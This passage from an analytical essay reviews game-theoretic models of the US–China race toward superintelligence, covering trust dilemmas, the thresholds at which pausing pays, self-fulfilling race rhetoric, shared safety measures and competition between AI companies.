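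For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman consider the race a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Cooperating is then the better choice if the rival's chance of cooperating is above one in nine. The threshold in the first game above was two in three. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the threshold is this low because of the payoffs, which they chose for illustration and didn't estimate.

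Another of their examples shows when a rational state would race anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if America doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. But if China would build mainly out of fear of an American project, the true chance of China going ahead alone might be below 10 percent, and America would be safer holding back.

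Inspections could reduce the doubt, but inspectors who can confirm that a rival isn't building a weapon may also learn its military secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman apply this theory and think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the very largest data centres. This is doubtful now that American technology companies build huge data centres for their ordinary business.

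Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful about AI in general. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards that would make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or watermarks.

In other models too, the choice of game depends on what the model includes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines both games and includes the returns that countries earn on AI before AGI arrives, according to Roussel and colleagues. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and loss of control to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

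### When pausing is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a disaster would have to be for a selfish state to prefer pausing. In their model, racing brings a 15 percent risk of disaster if the racer wins, and pausing brings none. C is the harm from a disaster relative to the benefit of winning safely, W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ is the uncertainty about who would win.

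Their formulas give the following thresholds when the two states are equally capable:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pausing pays if the rival pauses and C is at least | Pausing pays even if the rival races and C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, they are in a trust dilemma. Greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds, because a state that races is less sure of getting ahead.

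Unequal states can make different choices. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader is likely to win anyway and has little to gain from the extra risk, whereas racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The follower can therefore exploit the leader's restraint in this range, even though pausing is still the leader's better choice.

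When both states choose the "moratorium" in this model, one of them still wins, but does so safely. This is closer to slow, careful development than to the prohibition of superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in October 2025. Two of the paper's seven co-authors are affiliated with the institute. Each state chooses only once, so the model can't show whether a pause would last.

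Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high. They cite warnings by scientists, opinion polls, President Biden's order on AI safety and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence for a pause between two rivals. The public opinion polls they give figures for are mainly American, Trump has revoked Biden's order, and Britain and the United States have both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The warning in Qiushi about AI escaping human control is better evidence that some people close to the Chinese leadership share the concern.

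### Which assumptions fit the evidence on diffusion

In these models, each state understands the game and chooses the best reply to the other's strategy. The evidence on national AI policies suggests that governments respond to each other more slowly and unevenly than that. They readily copy goals and wording, but this is weak evidence about whether they would copy a pause, which could make them lose a lead.

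The United States and China have reacted most clearly to measures aimed directly at them, such as export controls. China matched American restraint in the negotiated export truce of late 2025, but not when the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip without a deal. Both cases concern trade, however, and neither government gave up any of its own AI development.

The evidence also does not support treating the rival's decision to race as fixed. Part of China's chip programme would have gone ahead without American controls and part was probably a reaction to them, but nobody has measured the proportions.

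Restraint could also spread without trust. A serious accident might raise C in Washington and Beijing at the same time, and both governments could then pause for their own reasons.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Rendall and colleagues argue that Americans may bring about the race they fear. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who describes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In public, at least, China doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. But if Chinese leaders come to believe that America is racing for dominance, they may feel forced to join in.

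A forum post by Mateusz, then at the research group Convergence Analysis, gives an example. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Had Congress followed the recommendation, it might have given China a reason to start doing so.

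This argument works in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first game above, two states will both show restraint if each thinks the other is 75 percent likely to do so. If speeches about a race lower that estimate to 60 percent, both will race, although nothing about the technology has changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would race with or without the speeches.

The Manhattan Project shows that fear of a race can be enough to start a real programme. American scientists and officials worried that Germany would build a bomb first. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. Mateusz argues that the American bomb then led the Soviet Union to build its own.

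Those who favour racing reply that China would race regardless, so American restraint would only give it the lead. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a writer who says that "there is no pause button" and that nobody could enforce a treaty. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to make its AI safe, while a country in a close race would risk falling behind.

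The argument for seeking a lead is sound if the lead is large and the leader uses it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt both conditions. They think China might attack before America reached superintelligence, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. Racing for a lead may also make the rival speed up, leaving the gap as small as before.

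Neither side of this dispute has shown what China would do if the United States held back. The self-fulfilling argument is most convincing for superintelligence, because the Chinese government hasn't publicly committed to building it. It is much less convincing for chips and military AI, where China had large plans before most of the American talk began. Chinese policy also shows clearer responses to American actions than to American speeches. A good test of the argument would be whether Chinese documents began to justify spending on AGI by citing American plans for it, and whether the spending then rose.

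### Restraint that a rival can't exploit

A government that doesn't know how its rival will respond can look for measures that help whatever the rival does. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for making AI safe, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing may also show that a government isn't trying to win regardless of the risks.

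However, Hatz summarises a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which investing in safety sometimes raises the overall risk, because states deploy immature systems sooner once they seem less dangerous. Shared safety methods would therefore help most if governments also agreed not to use them as a reason to deploy systems sooner.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' military AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. These measures don't depend on guessing correctly about China, although China might still see some of the military ones as a threat.

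### Races between companies

Roussel and colleagues cite a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that opposed a moratorium by pointing to the roadmap to superintelligence announced by Alibaba's chief executive. The roadmap is evidence of what a Chinese company wants, not of what the Chinese government would do if America paused. A race between companies has different remedies from a race between governments.

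A company usually has more rivals than a superpower does. Suppose five companies play the trust dilemma, and a single racer spoils restraint for the others. If each of a company's four rivals has an independent 90 percent chance of restraining itself, the chance that all four do is only 66 percent. That is just below the two thirds the company needs to restrain itself, so it races, even though it trusts each rival a great deal.

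Companies also bear less of the harm from a disaster. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, the company's owners could lose their investment, but the public would suffer most of the harm. A company may therefore accept a risk that its own government would reject if it counted the harm to all its citizens. Brundage says that fierce competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety and security.

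A government can stop a race between companies on its territory by making the same rules binding on all of them, but no authority can do this for governments. Companies, however, use the race between states as an argument against such rules. Mateusz quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling the US Senate in 2023 that one danger of regulation was that American industry would slow down and "China or somebody else" would progress faster.

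An agreement between states wouldn't by itself end the race between companies. American companies would still compete with each other for customers, so Washington would have to pass laws to comply with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe think companies might cooperate if doing so brought them government contracts at higher prices and protected their access to valuable markets.

Measures that ease the race between companies can intensify the race between countries. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, since fewer competitors usually means less risk. In their model with no information and full enmity, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the chance of disaster from 60 percent to zero when μ is 2. But if Washington merged the leading American companies into one national project, China might see a bid for military dominance and start its own.
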